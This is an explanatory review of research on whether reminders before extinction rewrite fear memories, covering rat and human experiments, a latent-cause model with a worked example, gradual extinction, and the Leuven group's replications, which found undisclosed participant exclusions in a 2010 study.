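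A day after extinction, every group that had heard the 53 tones showed less fear than the rats that had heard none. After 21 days, fear had fully recovered in the rats given ordinary extinction, but the other three treatments still protected against its return. Compared directly with ordinary extinction, the reversed order gave a significant benefit, while the benefit of the usual order just missed significance (p = 0.07). As with alcohol seeking, destabilisation cannot explain the benefit of the reversed order.

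### Fear that is still there after three hours

A second experiment by Ponnusamy and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. When anisomycin disrupts consolidation or reconsolidation, the animal still shows the memory for several hours but loses it by the next day. Researchers take this delay as a sign that the drug prevents storage rather than just suppressing the expression of fear. If retrieval-extinction also works by disrupting storage, the fear should still be present a few hours later.

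Ponnusamy and colleagues therefore tested new groups of about eight rats 3.25 hours after extinction. Rats given the reminder before extinction froze about 75% of the time, nearly as much as rats that had no extinction (78%). Rats given ordinary extinction, the reversed order or immediate extinction showed much less fear. Separate rats tested at 24 hours showed little fear after any of the four treatments. Ponnusamy and colleagues concluded that giving the reminder first may disrupt reconsolidation, while giving it after extinction probably makes the extinction memory easier to retrieve.

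This result is hard to explain by stronger extinction, because a stronger safety memory should have reduced fear at three hours too. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that safe experience rewrites the memory. Ponnusamy and colleagues point out that if the tone's link with the shock had already changed during extinction, fear should have been low at both tests. The delay fits a failure to store the old memory again, but the slow relearning in Monfils's rats fits an altered memory better than a lost one, so no single version of the reconsolidation account explains both results well.

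### The time window and the molecules

Supporters of updating have two further replies to the enhanced-extinction account. One is that the effect has a time window. If spacing or variety were enough, gaps of 6 or 24 hours should have protected Monfils's rats at least as well as the shorter gaps, but they did not.

This is a good argument against simple spacing, but a time window does not have to come from reconsolidation. In *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect*, Cahill and Milton review experiments in which rats remembered the extinction of a fear better if they had explored an unfamiliar arena one hour before it, but not six hours before. Exploring the arena an hour after extinction also worked. The benefit lasted up to a week, and the fear resisted reinstatement. Because the arena was new to the rats, it probably did not work by reminding them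 of the shock. Novelty seems to have helped the brain store the extinction memory, and it produced both a window of a few hours and an effect that did not depend on order.

Cahill and Milton suggest that successful reminders might all increase dopamine in the medial prefrontal cortex. L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, strengthens the storage of extinction memories and reduces spontaneous recovery and renewal. When they wrote, nobody had directly measured dopamine during retrieval-extinction, so their suggestion was only a hypothesis.

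The other reply is that retrieval-extinction and ordinary extinction leave different molecular traces. In Monfils's rats, a second tone reversed the phosphorylation of GluR1 if it came an hour after the first, but not if it came after three minutes, which is about the spacing used in ordinary extinction. Cahill and Milton also describe experiments by Clem and Huganir on calcium-permeable AMPA receptors, which amygdala synapses gain after fear conditioning. Retrieval-extinction reduced the number of these receptors in mice, but ordinary extinction did not. In mice with a mutation that prevented phosphorylation of GluR1 at serine 845, retrieval-extinction no longer protected against spontaneous recovery and renewal.

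These results suggest that retrieval-extinction weakens synapses that fear learning had strengthened, which is more than the enhanced-extinction account requires. Other molecular findings are less clear. In one laboratory, a peptide that stops cells from taking in AMPA receptors blocked the benefit of retrieval-extinction but did not affect ordinary extinction. In other laboratories, the same peptide blocked ordinary extinction. Nimodipine, a drug that blocks one type of calcium channel, prevented one effect of retrieval-extinction when given after the reminder. Destabilisation needs these channels, but so does the benefit of novelty for extinction, so this result could fit either explanation.

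Cahill and Milton proposed two tests that should better distinguish the accounts. Destabilisation in the amygdala requires NMDA receptors with the GluN2B subunit, so if retrieval-extinction updates the memory, blocking these receptors should remove its benefit. The enzyme calcineurin increases in the amygdala during extinction but not after a brief reminder, so stronger extinction should produce more of it. Neither prediction had been tested by 2019. They also thought small differences in procedure might determine whether retrieval-extinction updates the memory or strengthens extinction, and that behaviour would be the same either way. If so, showing updating in one experiment would not show that it happened in another.

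### A memory that includes the drug

A rat can become amnesic after a reminder and a drug, without any extinction training, so stronger extinction cannot explain this kind of amnesia. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio explain it by what they call memory integration. While a memory is active, whatever the animal is experiencing can become part of it, including the bodily state a drug produces. That state then becomes one of the cues the animal needs to retrieve the memory. A rat tested the next day without the drug lacks this cue and shows no fear, although the memory of the shock is still there.

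Researchers can test the idea by giving the drug again before the memory test. Alfei, Ferrer Monti and colleagues, in *Generalization and Recovery of Post-Retrieval Amnesia*, cite several experiments in which recreating the conditions of the reminder this way brought back a lost memory, including some with drugs that did not interfere with protein synthesis. If the first dose had erased the memory, a second could not have restored it, so these results are strong evidence that at least some amnesia after a reminder is a failure of retrieval.

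Integration need not involve a drug. New information that an animal takes in during a reminder could also become part of the memory, which would then be harder to retrieve in situations that lack that information. If this account is right, there should be less amnesia the more a test resembles the reminder.

### The midazolam experiments

Alfei and colleagues, a group led from KU Leuven in Belgium, tested this prediction against the view that drugs damage the memory. They used midazolam, a sedative that strengthens the effect of the inhibitory transmitter GABA and can cause amnesia when given after a reminder. Rats received two shocks in chamber A. The next day, as a reminder, they spent two minutes in a chamber without a shock, then received an injection of midazolam or salt water. A day later, the researchers measured how much the rats froze.

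The reminder took place either in chamber A or in a similar chamber, B. In a preliminary experiment, rats trained in A froze just as much in B, so B was an effective reminder. But their fear returned in A after extinction in B, which showed that they could also tell the chambers apart.

If midazolam damages the memory of the shock, a rat reminded in B should later show less fear everywhere. If the rat needs the conditions of the reminder to retrieve the memory, it should show the least amnesia when tested in B again. Alfei and colleagues found neither pattern. (Chamber C in the table is a third chamber that resembled both the others.)

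| Reminder and drug | Test | Prediction if the drug damages the memory | Prediction if the memory includes the conditions of the reminder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Amnesia | More amnesia than in a rat reminded and tested in B | Amnesia |
| B | B | Amnesia | Relatively little amnesia | Amnesia |
| B | A | Amnesia | More amnesia than in B | No amnesia |
| B | C | Amnesia | More amnesia than in B | No amnesia |

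The experiment that compared chambers A and B used eight rats per group. Midazolam reduced fear by 1.7 standard deviations when both the reminder and the test were in B, but by less than 0.1 when the test was in A.

A supporter of reconsolidation could reply that B reactivates only part of the memory. Features of A that B lacks, such as a particular smell or light, might stay linked to the shock and bring the fear back when the rat returns to A. Alfei and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways.

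First, they gave the rats shocks during the reminder in B, reasoning that a shock should reactivate everything the rats had linked with it, including the features found only in A. They gave these shocks 30 seconds earlier than during training. When the timing was unchanged, midazolam had no effect, apparently because a memory does not destabilise unless something unexpected happens. With the earlier shocks, midazolam caused amnesia in B but still not in A.

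Second, they tested rats in chamber C, designed so that B also had every feature C shared with A. If the drug had destroyed the link between the shock and the features common to all three chambers, rats given the drug should have had no reason to fear C. But they froze as much as rats given salt water. This experiment used 108 rats, but the overall evidence that the effect of the drug, midazolam, depended on the test chamber was borderline (p = 0.05), so the result in C is less secure than the result in A.

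The pattern resembles extinction, in which fear also falls in the place of treatment and returns elsewhere. Alfei and colleagues take this as a sign that the amnesia is a problem of retrieval, although not the one that integration describes. They suggest that a rat in B may form a separate memory that B is dangerous, and that midazolam may stop the brain from storing it. The original memory of A would then be untouched. They acknowledge, however, that midazolam did not prevent rats from storing a new fear in earlier experiments.

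Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten, from the same laboratory, later made a broader version of the argument in 2022. According to the Psychonomic Society's *A reconsideration of reconsolidation*, they argued that a reminder may lead to a new memory that competes with the old one, and that many experiments on amnesia after a reminder cannot distinguish this from a change to the old memory. In their view, researchers too often treat the amnesia itself as proof of reconsolidation.

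The midazolam results show that a drug given after an effective reminder can remove fear in one place and leave it intact in another. If fear had been tested only in the place of the reminder, its loss would have looked like erasure. But the results do not show that every such amnesia is a retrieval failure. When the reminder took place in the original chamber, the loss of fear carried over to B, as the reconsolidation account predicts. Midazolam also affects protein synthesis only indirectly, so the results might not hold for anisomycin.

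### Fear that disappears within half an hour

Most experiments on retrieval-extinction in people test for fear a day later. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, also tested much sooner. Schiller, who led the first human experiments, was a co-author.

They analysed data from 57 participants in their first study, which used much the same procedure as Schiller's. Thirty people had the reminder ten minutes before extinction, and the other 27 had extinction without it. Half an hour later, everyone received four unsignalled shocks and saw the squares again. Fear, measured by skin conductance, returned in the group without a reminder but not in the group with one. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.048).

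Half an hour is too early for reconsolidation as researchers usually describe it. A benefit that comes from storing a changed memory, or from failing to store the old one, should appear only after several hours, as it does with anisomycin. A faster kind of updating could still be involved. The second tone in Monfils's experiments changed GluR1 within minutes, and if the synapse weakened that fast, fear might fall before any new proteins were needed. But the reminder can help without the slow process that gives reconsolidation its name.

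The second study, with 79 participants, tested how long the effect lasted and whether it was specific to one cue. All participants saw two squares paired with shocks, but were reminded of only one before extinction of both. Separate groups then received the four unsignalled shocks and the fear test after 30 minutes, 6 hours or 24 hours.

- After 30 minutes, fear returned to neither square.
- After 6 hours, it returned to both.
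- After 24 hours, it returned only to the square that participants had not been reminded of.

Ni and colleagues attribute the 24-hour result to reconsolidation and the 30-minute result to a temporary suppression of the memory, similar to deliberately pushing a thought out of mind. In the 30-minute group, people who said they were good at controlling unwanted thoughts showed less return of fear (correlations of −0.46 and −0.41 for the two squares). The later groups showed no such relationship.

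Taken at face value, the 6-hour result means that the fear missing at 30 minutes was still stored. It also fits the findings in Ponnusamy's rats fairly well, since they too were afraid a few hours after retrieval-extinction and much less afraid the next day. However, the volunteers had just received new shocks before their test, and the rats had not.

The third study, with 75 participants, tested whether the early effect depends on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control of thought and behaviour. During the ten-minute break, Ni and colleagues applied 40 seconds of magnetic pulses in a pattern meant to reduce activity in the brain area below. Some participants received the pulses over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and others, as a control, over the top of the head. Half of the groups had a reminder and half did not. An hour after extinction, fear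 returned in every group except the one with a reminder and control stimulation. The early benefit therefore seemed to depend on both a reminder and a normally working prefrontal cortex.

The stimulation also affected responses during extinction, although the groups finished at similar levels. The stimulation could therefore have made extinction less effective instead of preventing a separate act of suppression. That explanation would fit the enhanced-extinction account just as well.

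### What the reviewers doubted

In the two reviewers' reports that eLife published on *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, the most serious reservation concerns the square that never came with a shock. In the second study, the 30-minute group's responses to this safe square were unusually high on the first test trial. This lowers the fear score, which is the response to a shock-paired square minus the response to the safe one. The participants may therefore have been wary of every square after the new shocks, rather than unafraid of the shock-paired ones. One reviewer observed that the 30-minute and 6-hour groups otherwise looked identical. If so, the apparent return of fear between 30 minutes and 6 hours may result from how Ni and colleagues calculated the score.

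The exclusions were also uneven across groups. In the first study, all eight people excluded for having no measurable skin response came from the group without a reminder. In the second, 19 such exclusions came from the 30-minute group, 13 from the 24-hour group and only 5 from the 6-hour group. Random assignment would rarely produce numbers like these. The 6-hour group was also tested at a different time of day, which can affect skin conductance.

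The second study had no group without a reminder. People showed no fear of either square after 30 minutes, but this may have been because the reminder's benefit spread to both squares, as Ni and colleagues believe, or because this group would have shown little fear anyway. The third study partly fills this gap, because fear returned an hour after extinction in people who had the control stimulation and no reminder.

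One reviewer also questioned whether the results require two mechanisms. An early suppression might be the first stage of the lasting effect rather than a separate process. The other reviewer noted that animals often perform poorly at intermediate delays after learning. Researchers have attributed this pattern, called the Kamin effect, to retrieval failure. If the same thing happened here, people tested after 6 hours might have had temporary trouble retrieving the memory of extinction.

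After two rounds of revision, the journal rated Ni and colleagues' evidence for the role of the prefrontal cortex as "solid", but judged that inconsistencies in the analyses left some other claims with limited support. The evidence that the prefrontal cortex contributes to the early effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that fear disappears, returns and disappears again. To establish that sequence, researchers would need to show it in the responses to the shock-paired squares themselves and include a no-reminder group at each delay.

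## The view that inferred causes decide what is changed

Extinction might rewrite a fear memory in some conditions and add a second memory in others. One theory holds that the outcome depends on whether the animal takes the missing shock as new information about a familiar situation or as a sign that it is in a new one. Similarly, a café regular who gets a bad coffee might think less of the usual barista, or might guess that somebody else made it and keep the same opinion of the barista.

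In 2017 Samuel Gershman, Marie Monfils, Kenneth Norman and Yael Niv turned this idea into a mathematical model in *The computational nature of memory modification*. The learner in the model explains events by latent causes, which are unobserved states of the world that make certain events occur together. For a rat, one cause might be "the period when tones come with shocks" and another "the period when tones come alone". On each trial the learner estimates the probability that each known cause, or a new one, is active, and revises each cause's associations in proportion to that probability. Attributing the tone-alone trials to the old cause weakens the fear association itself, whereas attributing them to a new cause leaves the old association intact, so the fear can return.

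### How the learner assigns a trial to a cause

The learner starts by favouring causes that have been at work often and recently. For trial t, which happens at time τ(t), the prior probabilities are

P(k) ∝ Σ 1 / (τ(t) − τ(s)) for a known cause k

P(new) ∝ α for a new cause

The sum covers every earlier trial s that the learner has assigned to cause k, and each adds 1 divided by the time since it happened. The constant α sets how readily the learner infers a new cause, and is unrelated to the α in the Rescorla–Wagner equation. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each quantity by the total of all of them gives the probabilities.

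The learner then checks how well each cause predicts what actually happened. This is the likelihood:

L(k) = N(r; Σ w(k,d)·x(d), σ²) × Π N(x(d); m(k,d), v(k))

N(a; b, c) is the height at point a of a bell curve with mean b and variance c. The first bell curve concerns the shock. The term r is 1 if the shock came and 0 if it did not, and x(d) is 1 if cue d is present and 0 if absent. The weight of the link between cue d and the shock under cause k is w(k,d). The sum adds the predictions of all the cues present. The variance σ² determines how far the shock can differ from the prediction before the learner finds it surprising. The other bell curves concern the cues and are multiplied together across them (Π). The term m(k,d) is the strength of cue d that the learner expects under cause k, given the trials already assigned to it, and v(k) is the variance around that expectation.

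Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into a posterior probability, q(k), which is the learner's belief that cause k produced this trial:

q(k) = L(k)·P(k) / Σ L(j)·P(j)

The sum in the denominator covers every cause j, including a new one. An exact calculation would have to consider every way of dividing the past trials among causes, so the model keeps only the most probable cause of each earlier trial.

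Finally, the learner changes the weights:

w(k,d) ← w(k,d) + η · x(d) · q(k) · (r − Σ w(k,d)·x(d))

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old weight, and η is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the actual shock and the shock that cause k predicted. Apart from q(k), this is essentially the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If α is zero, the learner never infers a second cause, q(k) is always 1, and extinction is again unlearning.

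The learner predicts the next shock by averaging the predictions for all the causes, weighting each by that cause's probability given the cue and the time. An S-shaped curve converts that average into a level of freezing.

### The same trial after a day and after a month

Suppose, for illustration, that a rat has had ten pairings of a tone with a shock, all assigned to one cause, and that the weight of the link is now 0.8. The rat then hears the tone once without a shock, either a day or a month after the pairings. In the published simulations, a day is 20 units of time and a month is 200, with α = 0.1, η = 0.3 and σ² = 0.4. To simplify the arithmetic, the example treats the ten pairings as simultaneous and leaves out the likelihood of the tone, which differs little between the causes. A new cause has a weight of zero and so predicts no shock.

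| Step | Pairings a day ago | Pairings a month ago |
|---|---|---|
| Prior support for the old cause | 10 × 1/20 = 0.50 | 10 × 1/200 = 0.05 |
| Prior support for a new cause | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of no shock under the old cause, if it is 1 under a new cause | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the old cause | 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.10) = 69% | 0.022 / (0.022 + 0.10) = 18% |
| Change in the old weight | 0.80 to 0.63 | 0.80 to 0.76 |

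The likelihood of 0.45 is calculated from the bell curve as exp(−0.8² / (2 × 0.4)). The rat heard the same tone and received no shock in both cases, but after a day the trial counts mostly against the old association, while after a month it mostly starts a new one.

The size of the surprise also matters, and the old memory changes most at an intermediate level. With the one-day figures, a prediction error of 0.2 gives the learner little to learn and lowers the old weight by only 0.05, while an error of 1 lowers it by 0.18. An error of 2, which would require a stronger shock in training, lowers it by only 0.02, because the learner attributes the trial almost entirely to a new cause.

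### Why a break might help

In ordinary extinction, the shock is missing on one trial after another. The errors accumulate until a new cause is the better explanation, and the old cause's weight then stops falling. Spontaneous recovery follows from how the prior depends on time. A day after extinction, an extinction trial is 20 units old and a conditioning trial from the day before is 40, so the extinction trial counts twice as much. A month later, the ages are about 200 and 220, and the two trials count almost equally. The old cause is now nearly as plausible as the new one, so some of the fear returns.

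To explain retrieval-extinction, the model also needs to assume that the learner keeps thinking between trials. After each trial, the learner estimates the causes, adjusts the weights, and estimates the causes again with the new weights. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this rumination and allows up to three rounds of it, depending on how long the learner has before the next trial.

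In the one-day example, three rounds would lower the old weight from 0.80 to 0.63, then 0.49, then 0.38. The probability of the old cause would rise from 69% to 75% and then 79%, because a cause that predicts less shock better fits a trial without shock. In the published simulation, the first round favours a new cause, and the later rounds pull the probability back towards the old one. By the time extinction starts, the missing shock is no longer very surprising, so the learner also assigns the remaining trials to the old cause, which weakens the old link further. Without a break, the next tone arrives after a single round, while the old link is still strong. After a very long break, the old weight has fallen somewhat, but so much time has passed that the learner assigns the extinction trials to a new cause.

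Schiller and colleagues raised the objection to their own procedure that the first trial of ordinary extinction is also a reminder. The model answers this objection by treating the reminder as an ordinary extinction trial, so that only the interval after it differs from ordinary extinction. The model also needs no separate reconsolidation process.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation, though. The simulated breaks lasted 0, 3 and 100 units. If 20 units are a day, 3 units are about three and a half hours and 100 units are five days. In Monfils's rats, a break of six hours, or 5 units, was too long. That is much closer to the 3-unit break that worked in the simulation than to the 100-unit break that failed. The paper describes its time units as somewhat arbitrary and reports that the results do not depend strongly on them, but the model does not derive the six-hour limit.

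The model also predicts that distracting an animal during the break will abolish the benefit. Schiller's volunteers watched television during their break, so they were at least partly distracted, although they may still have ruminated about the electric shocks.

### Drugs, old memories and unfamiliar rooms

The same model accounts for the drug experiments if a drug such as anisomycin weakens each cause's associations in proportion to that cause's probability at the time. In the worked example, a drug given just after the tone would remove 69% of the day-old link but only 18% of the month-old one. Experiments have also found that older memories are harder to disrupt, although Nader's rats lost a fear that was 14 days old. Stronger memories are harder to disrupt too, which the model explains by the learner's greater surprise when the shock is missing, since this makes a new cause seem more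 likely.

The latent-cause model can also explain amnesia that wears off. In one experiment, rats that received anisomycin in the hippocampus after a reminder showed less fear a day later, but the fear had recovered by the sixth day. In the model, the drug leaves part of the old association intact, and the old cause becomes more plausible again as time passes. If the drug's effects on the body count as another cue, the model also reproduces the finding that a second dose before the test can restore a lost memory. The latent-cause view therefore allows some amnesia to be a failure of retrieval without implying that all of it is.

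The model is less convincing on the finding that a second tone soon after the first protects a fear memory from anisomycin. In the model, the second tone is assigned to a new "extinction" cause, so the drug damages that memory and spares the fear memory. But to explain Monfils's result, the model assigns tones played up to an hour after a reminder to the old cause. Both experiments used gaps of about an hour, so the two explanations are hard to reconcile.

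The model applies to two published failures of retrieval-extinction. Costanzi and colleagues trained mice to fear a chamber and, 29 days later, returned them to it for three minutes as a reminder. Extinction an hour after the reminder worked no better than extinction without it. Monfils had waited only one day, and the model predicts much less benefit after a long delay than after a short one, for the reason shown in the table. Another laboratory has since compared new and old fears directly and found the new ones easier to change.

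The other failure was by Chan and colleagues, whose rats still showed renewal and reinstatement after the procedure. The rats learned the fear in one box, then had the reminder and extinction in a different box in a different room, whereas Monfils only changed the appearance of a box and kept it in the same room. The simulations represented the place as an extra cue, with a value of 1 during conditioning. Fear renewed less when this value was 0.8 during the reminder and extinction than when it was 0, because a similar place makes the old cause more likely.

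These are explanations after the fact. Neither Costanzi nor Chan varied the supposedly decisive condition within the experiment, so something else could have caused the failure. Other failures involved differences that the model does not represent, such as the pitch of the tone or the emotional content of the pictures used as cues.

### How much fitting, and what is missing

*The computational nature of memory modification* used one set of parameter values for nearly all its simulations, which is a strength in a model that covers so many experiments. But the simulations were meant to reproduce which groups showed more fear, not the exact amounts. The values were chosen by hand, and those that convert predicted shock into freezing were fitted to the retrieval-extinction data. The limit of three rounds of rumination was chosen because it matched the data best, so the simulated break succeeds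 partly because of that choice.

Huang, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease*, fitted the model to individual mice across conditioning, extinction and reinstatement. For one healthy mouse, simulated freezing followed real freezing when α was 2.4 and there were up to nine rounds of rumination, compared with 0.1 and three in the original simulations. The model can therefore describe an individual animal, but because its settings can vary this much, a good fit is weaker evidence that animals infer causes.

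Some results are beyond the model in its present form:

- It predicts that spontaneous recovery is never complete, because the old cause can approach the newer one in plausibility but not overtake it. In Quirk's rats it was complete.
- It works trial by trial, so it cannot represent the length of a single reminder, which often determines what a drug does.
- It has a single rule for changing weights. It therefore cannot explain why blocking the breakdown of proteins protects a memory from a drug that blocks their synthesis.
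- It lowers the old association during the break and the extinction session, so it cannot easily explain why Ponnusamy's rats were still afraid three hours later.

### Gradual extinction in rats

If a large surprise makes an animal infer a new cause, removing the shock gradually should lead the animal to keep attributing the trials to the old cause. Extinction that includes a few shocks would then protect better against the return of fear than extinction with none.

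*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this before the full model existed. Rats had three pairings of a tone with a footshock and, a day later, heard the tone 24 times. The standard group received no shocks during this second session. In the gradual group, shocks followed tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so they became less frequent. A reverse group received the same number of shocks, after tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent. No group received shocks with the last nine tones.

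One experiment, with 15 or 16 rats per group, tested for spontaneous recovery after 30 days. In the other, with 8 to 12 per group, the rats received two unsignalled shocks one day after extinction and heard the tone again the next day. The table gives the percentage of time the rats froze during the tone.

| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction (second experiment) | After unsignalled shocks |
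|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The gradual group showed significantly less return of fear in both experiments. The reverse group is the important control because it received the same number of shocks and differed only in their order.

The reinstatement result is much more persuasive than the spontaneous recovery result. After 30 days, freezing in the standard group had risen by only four percentage points, so there was little recovery for the gradual schedule to prevent. After the unsignalled shocks, freezing rose by 41 points in the standard group and 6 in the gradual group. However, the gradual group also froze less before the tone began, so part of the difference may have been due to less fear of the chamber.

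In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed one rat that had no data for the 30-day test, which did not change the main result. But the corrected analysis showed that freezing had risen in both the gradual and reverse groups a day after extinction, but not in the standard group. The gradual rats were thus more afraid than the standard rats the next day and less afraid a month later. Avoiding a second memory does not by itself explain why their fear fell after only four more tones.

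This experiment also does not directly confirm the 2017 model, which does not simulate gradual extinction. Gershman and colleagues concluded that a successful model of their data would have to include how the chance of a shock changes over time, because the gradual and reverse groups had the same overall rate of shocks. The weights and causes in the 2017 model do not represent this change.

Gradually weakening the shocks instead of making them rarer also works in rats. Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, halved the shock each day for three days, from 0.8 milliamps to 0.1, and then presented the tone alone. Individual experiments had about eight rats per group, and some showed a benefit only for spontaneous recovery or only for reinstatement. Across all six experiments, the 46 rats given gradual extinction showed clearly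 less spontaneous recovery than the 47 given standard extinction, although the two groups froze about equally at the end of training. Giving the same weak shocks in a scrambled order did not help, and neither did dropping immediately to the weakest shock.

If the weakening began in a different chamber from the original training, or three weeks after it, gradual extinction instead led to more recovery than standard extinction. Kennedy and colleagues were testing a related model by Cochran and Cisler, which had wrongly predicted that neither change would matter. In the 2017 model, elapsed time and unfamiliar surroundings both make a new cause more likely. This can explain why the benefit would disappear, but it is less clear why the gradual schedule would lead to more recovery than the standard one.

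### Gradual extinction in people

Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal of electrodermal conditional*, gave 108 volunteers the schedules that the rats had received in 2013. The cues were pictures of a fish and a bird, one of which was paired with a mild shock. The screen changed colour for extinction and changed back for the renewal test. The researchers measured skin conductance and asked the volunteers how strongly they expected a shock.

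The experiment could not show whether gradual extinction reduces renewal, because the gradual group had not lost its fear during extinction. On the last extinction trial, these volunteers still responded more to the shock-paired picture than to the safe one on both measures. The reverse group also still expected shocks. The standard group did lose its fear. Its expectation of shock later rose again, but its skin conductance showed no renewal, so that measure could not show whether another schedule would reduce it.

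The trial-by-trial ratings suggest that the experiment went wrong because the volunteers had worked out the sequence of shocks. In the gradual schedule, the gaps between shocks were two, three, four and five trials, so the next shock would have come six trials after the last, on trial 21. The volunteers' expectation of a shock kept rising until trial 21 and then fell. In the reverse group, expectation was high on trial 16, when that pattern would have produced its next shock. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is speculative, and recommend more shock-free trials at the end or one shock fewer.

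Earlier human results were mixed. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, tested 31 people with pictures of a spider and a scorpion, using a blast of air instead of a shock. The gradual group startled less in the reinstatement test, but as Wang and colleagues point out, that difference was already present at the end of extinction. Skin conductance and expectation showed no benefit. Three larger experiments by Quintero and colleagues, which measured only expectation, found no advantage for a gradual schedule in tests of relearning or reinstatement. The evidence that gradual extinction prevents the return of fear therefore comes almost entirely from rats.

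### Does the memory change during extinction at all?

Under the latent-cause view, what happens to the old association is decided when the cue appears without its outcome. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, using mice that had learned that two tones, A and B, could each be followed by sugar water. One group then heard only tone A, without the reward, until the mice stopped licking in response. When the rewards resumed, these mice relearned the association with tone A within a few trials, so the memory had survived.

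Another group of mice had the same unrewarded sessions with tone A, then several days of hearing only tone B, sometimes with the reward. They later relearned tone A more slowly than tone B, although experience with B should not have affected the memory of A if the mice had stored it under its own cause. Jeong and colleagues conclude that animals store the link between a cue and a reward as the share of rewards that the cue preceded, rather than how often a reward follows the cue. On their account, animals update this share when a reward arrives, so each reward without tone A weakens the link with A. In a similar procedure with shocks, giving mice extra shocks without the tone also slowed relearning.

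On this account, gradual extinction may teach an animal that shocks have become rare or weak while leaving its memory of what comes before a shock intact. A reminder and a break may change the usual timing of the trials enough for the animal to infer that it is in a different place, which makes the old memory harder to retrieve. Both procedures would then mask the fear memory, whereas in the latent-cause model they rewrite it.

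The result is a serious problem for the latent-cause view, but slow relearning is as ambiguous a sign of erasure here as it was in Monfils's rats. In another group, which heard unrewarded A and rewarded B in the same sessions, 40% of the mice never relearned to respond to A. Some of them may therefore have retained something that hindered relearning.

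## The view that the effect is not reliable

Stronger extinction, loss of access and latent causes could each explain why a reminder would change what happens to a fear. Tom Beckers, Laura Luyten, Anastasia Chalkia, Natalie Schroyens and others at KU Leuven doubt that reminders have this effect reliably enough to need explaining. They had wanted to use the published procedures in their own research, but when they tried them, the fear usually came back. Since then they have repeated some of the best-known experiments, reanalysed the data from one of them, and asked other laboratories for unpublished results.

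### Repeating the rat experiments

In 2017 Luyten and Beckers published a preregistered attempt to repeat the experiments of Monfils and colleagues. They publicly filed their design and planned analysis before collecting any data, so they could not later pick the analysis that gave the most interesting result. They copied the original procedure as closely as they could and ran all three standard tests: spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement. On every test, rats that heard a single reminder tone an hour before extinction showed no less return of fear than rats given ordinary extinction. Fear returned in the rats given ordinary extinction much as it had in the original experiments, so the experiment could have shown a benefit from the reminder.

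Supporters could more easily dismiss earlier failures because those experiments differed from the original. Chan's rats underwent extinction in a different room, and Costanzi's mice had a four-week-old fear. A close replication is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

This is only one attempt, and other laboratories have had more success. *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* (Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues, 2020) gives six examples of rodent experiments that found the benefit and six that did not. Monfils co-authored two of the studies that found it.

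### How the exclusions in the 2010 article came to light

The Leuven group also set out to repeat the main human experiment of Schiller and colleagues. They submitted the plan to the journal *Cortex* in November 2016 as a registered report. In this format, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and commits to publishing the result, whatever it is. A *Cortex* editorial, *The three R's of scientific integrity* (McIntosh and Chambers, 2020), describes what followed.

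Chalkia and colleagues began testing early in 2017. According to the 2010 article, participants stayed in the analysis only if they had responded more to the shock-paired square than to the safe one in the second half of training, by at least 0.1 microsiemens (the unit of skin conductance). By the end of extinction, the difference had to be below 0.1. Schiller and colleagues had reported excluding 6 of 71 people, or 8%. When Chalkia and colleagues applied the same criteria to their first 35 participants, about three-quarters failed to meet them.

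A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Leuven researchers stopped testing in March and asked for the original data. They had also noticed slightly different criteria in a later article by Schiller describing the same method. Schiller told them in April that the later criteria were accurate, but those would have excluded about as many people.

The data arrived in August. In September, Schiller told the journal that the six reported exclusions covered only people who had completed all three days. The researchers had dropped many more, around half of everyone enrolled, in what Schiller called "a judgment call after day 1 or 2 data became available".

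In July 2018, Schiller, Monfils and colleagues published a correction, *Addendum* (2018), that gave the number of participants as 126, where the original article had implied 71. They also listed criteria meant to describe who was included in the analysis, but three people in the analysis did not meet the criteria and nine people left out of it did.

Some exclusions of this kind are hard to avoid, but this study had no fixed rule for excluding participants, and readers of the article could not have known that.

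### The registered replication

To repeat the experiment, Chalkia and colleagues needed a rule that would select roughly the same kind of participants. Schiller and Phelps supplied one that matched about 93% of the original decisions. It had six conditions for learning and five for extinction, and a participant had to meet at least one of each. The cutoff varied between participants because it depended on how strongly each one responded to the shocks.

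This rule is lenient. Someone who responded more to the shock-paired square on the last trial of training counted as having learned, even if they had shown no difference on earlier trials. Chalkia and colleagues still had to test 246 people to obtain 124 they could analyse. They excluded 82 for not learning, 15 for not losing the fear, and 25 for other reasons, such as missed sessions and equipment failures. They suspect that so many people failed to learn because the shock followed the square only some of the time.

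Changing the rule after 35 people had taken part departed from the original plan. But the new rule came from the researchers who wrote the 2010 article, and the journal's editors and reviewers approved it, so it seems unlikely to have biased the result against the effect.

The procedure otherwise followed the original closely. Half of the participants saw the shock-paired square once and then watched ten minutes of *The Simpsons* before extinction. The other half watched the same episode without the reminder. The next day, everyone saw the squares again. After a break they received four unsignalled shocks, and then they saw the squares once more. (Schiller and colleagues had waited about a year to give the unsignalled shocks.)

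The table gives the difference between the responses to the two squares, as a fraction of each person's average response to the shock.

| Measure | Reminder (62 people) | No reminder (62 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Last trial of extinction | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| First trial the next day | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Spontaneous recovery | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Increase after unsignalled shocks | 0.22 | 0.21 |

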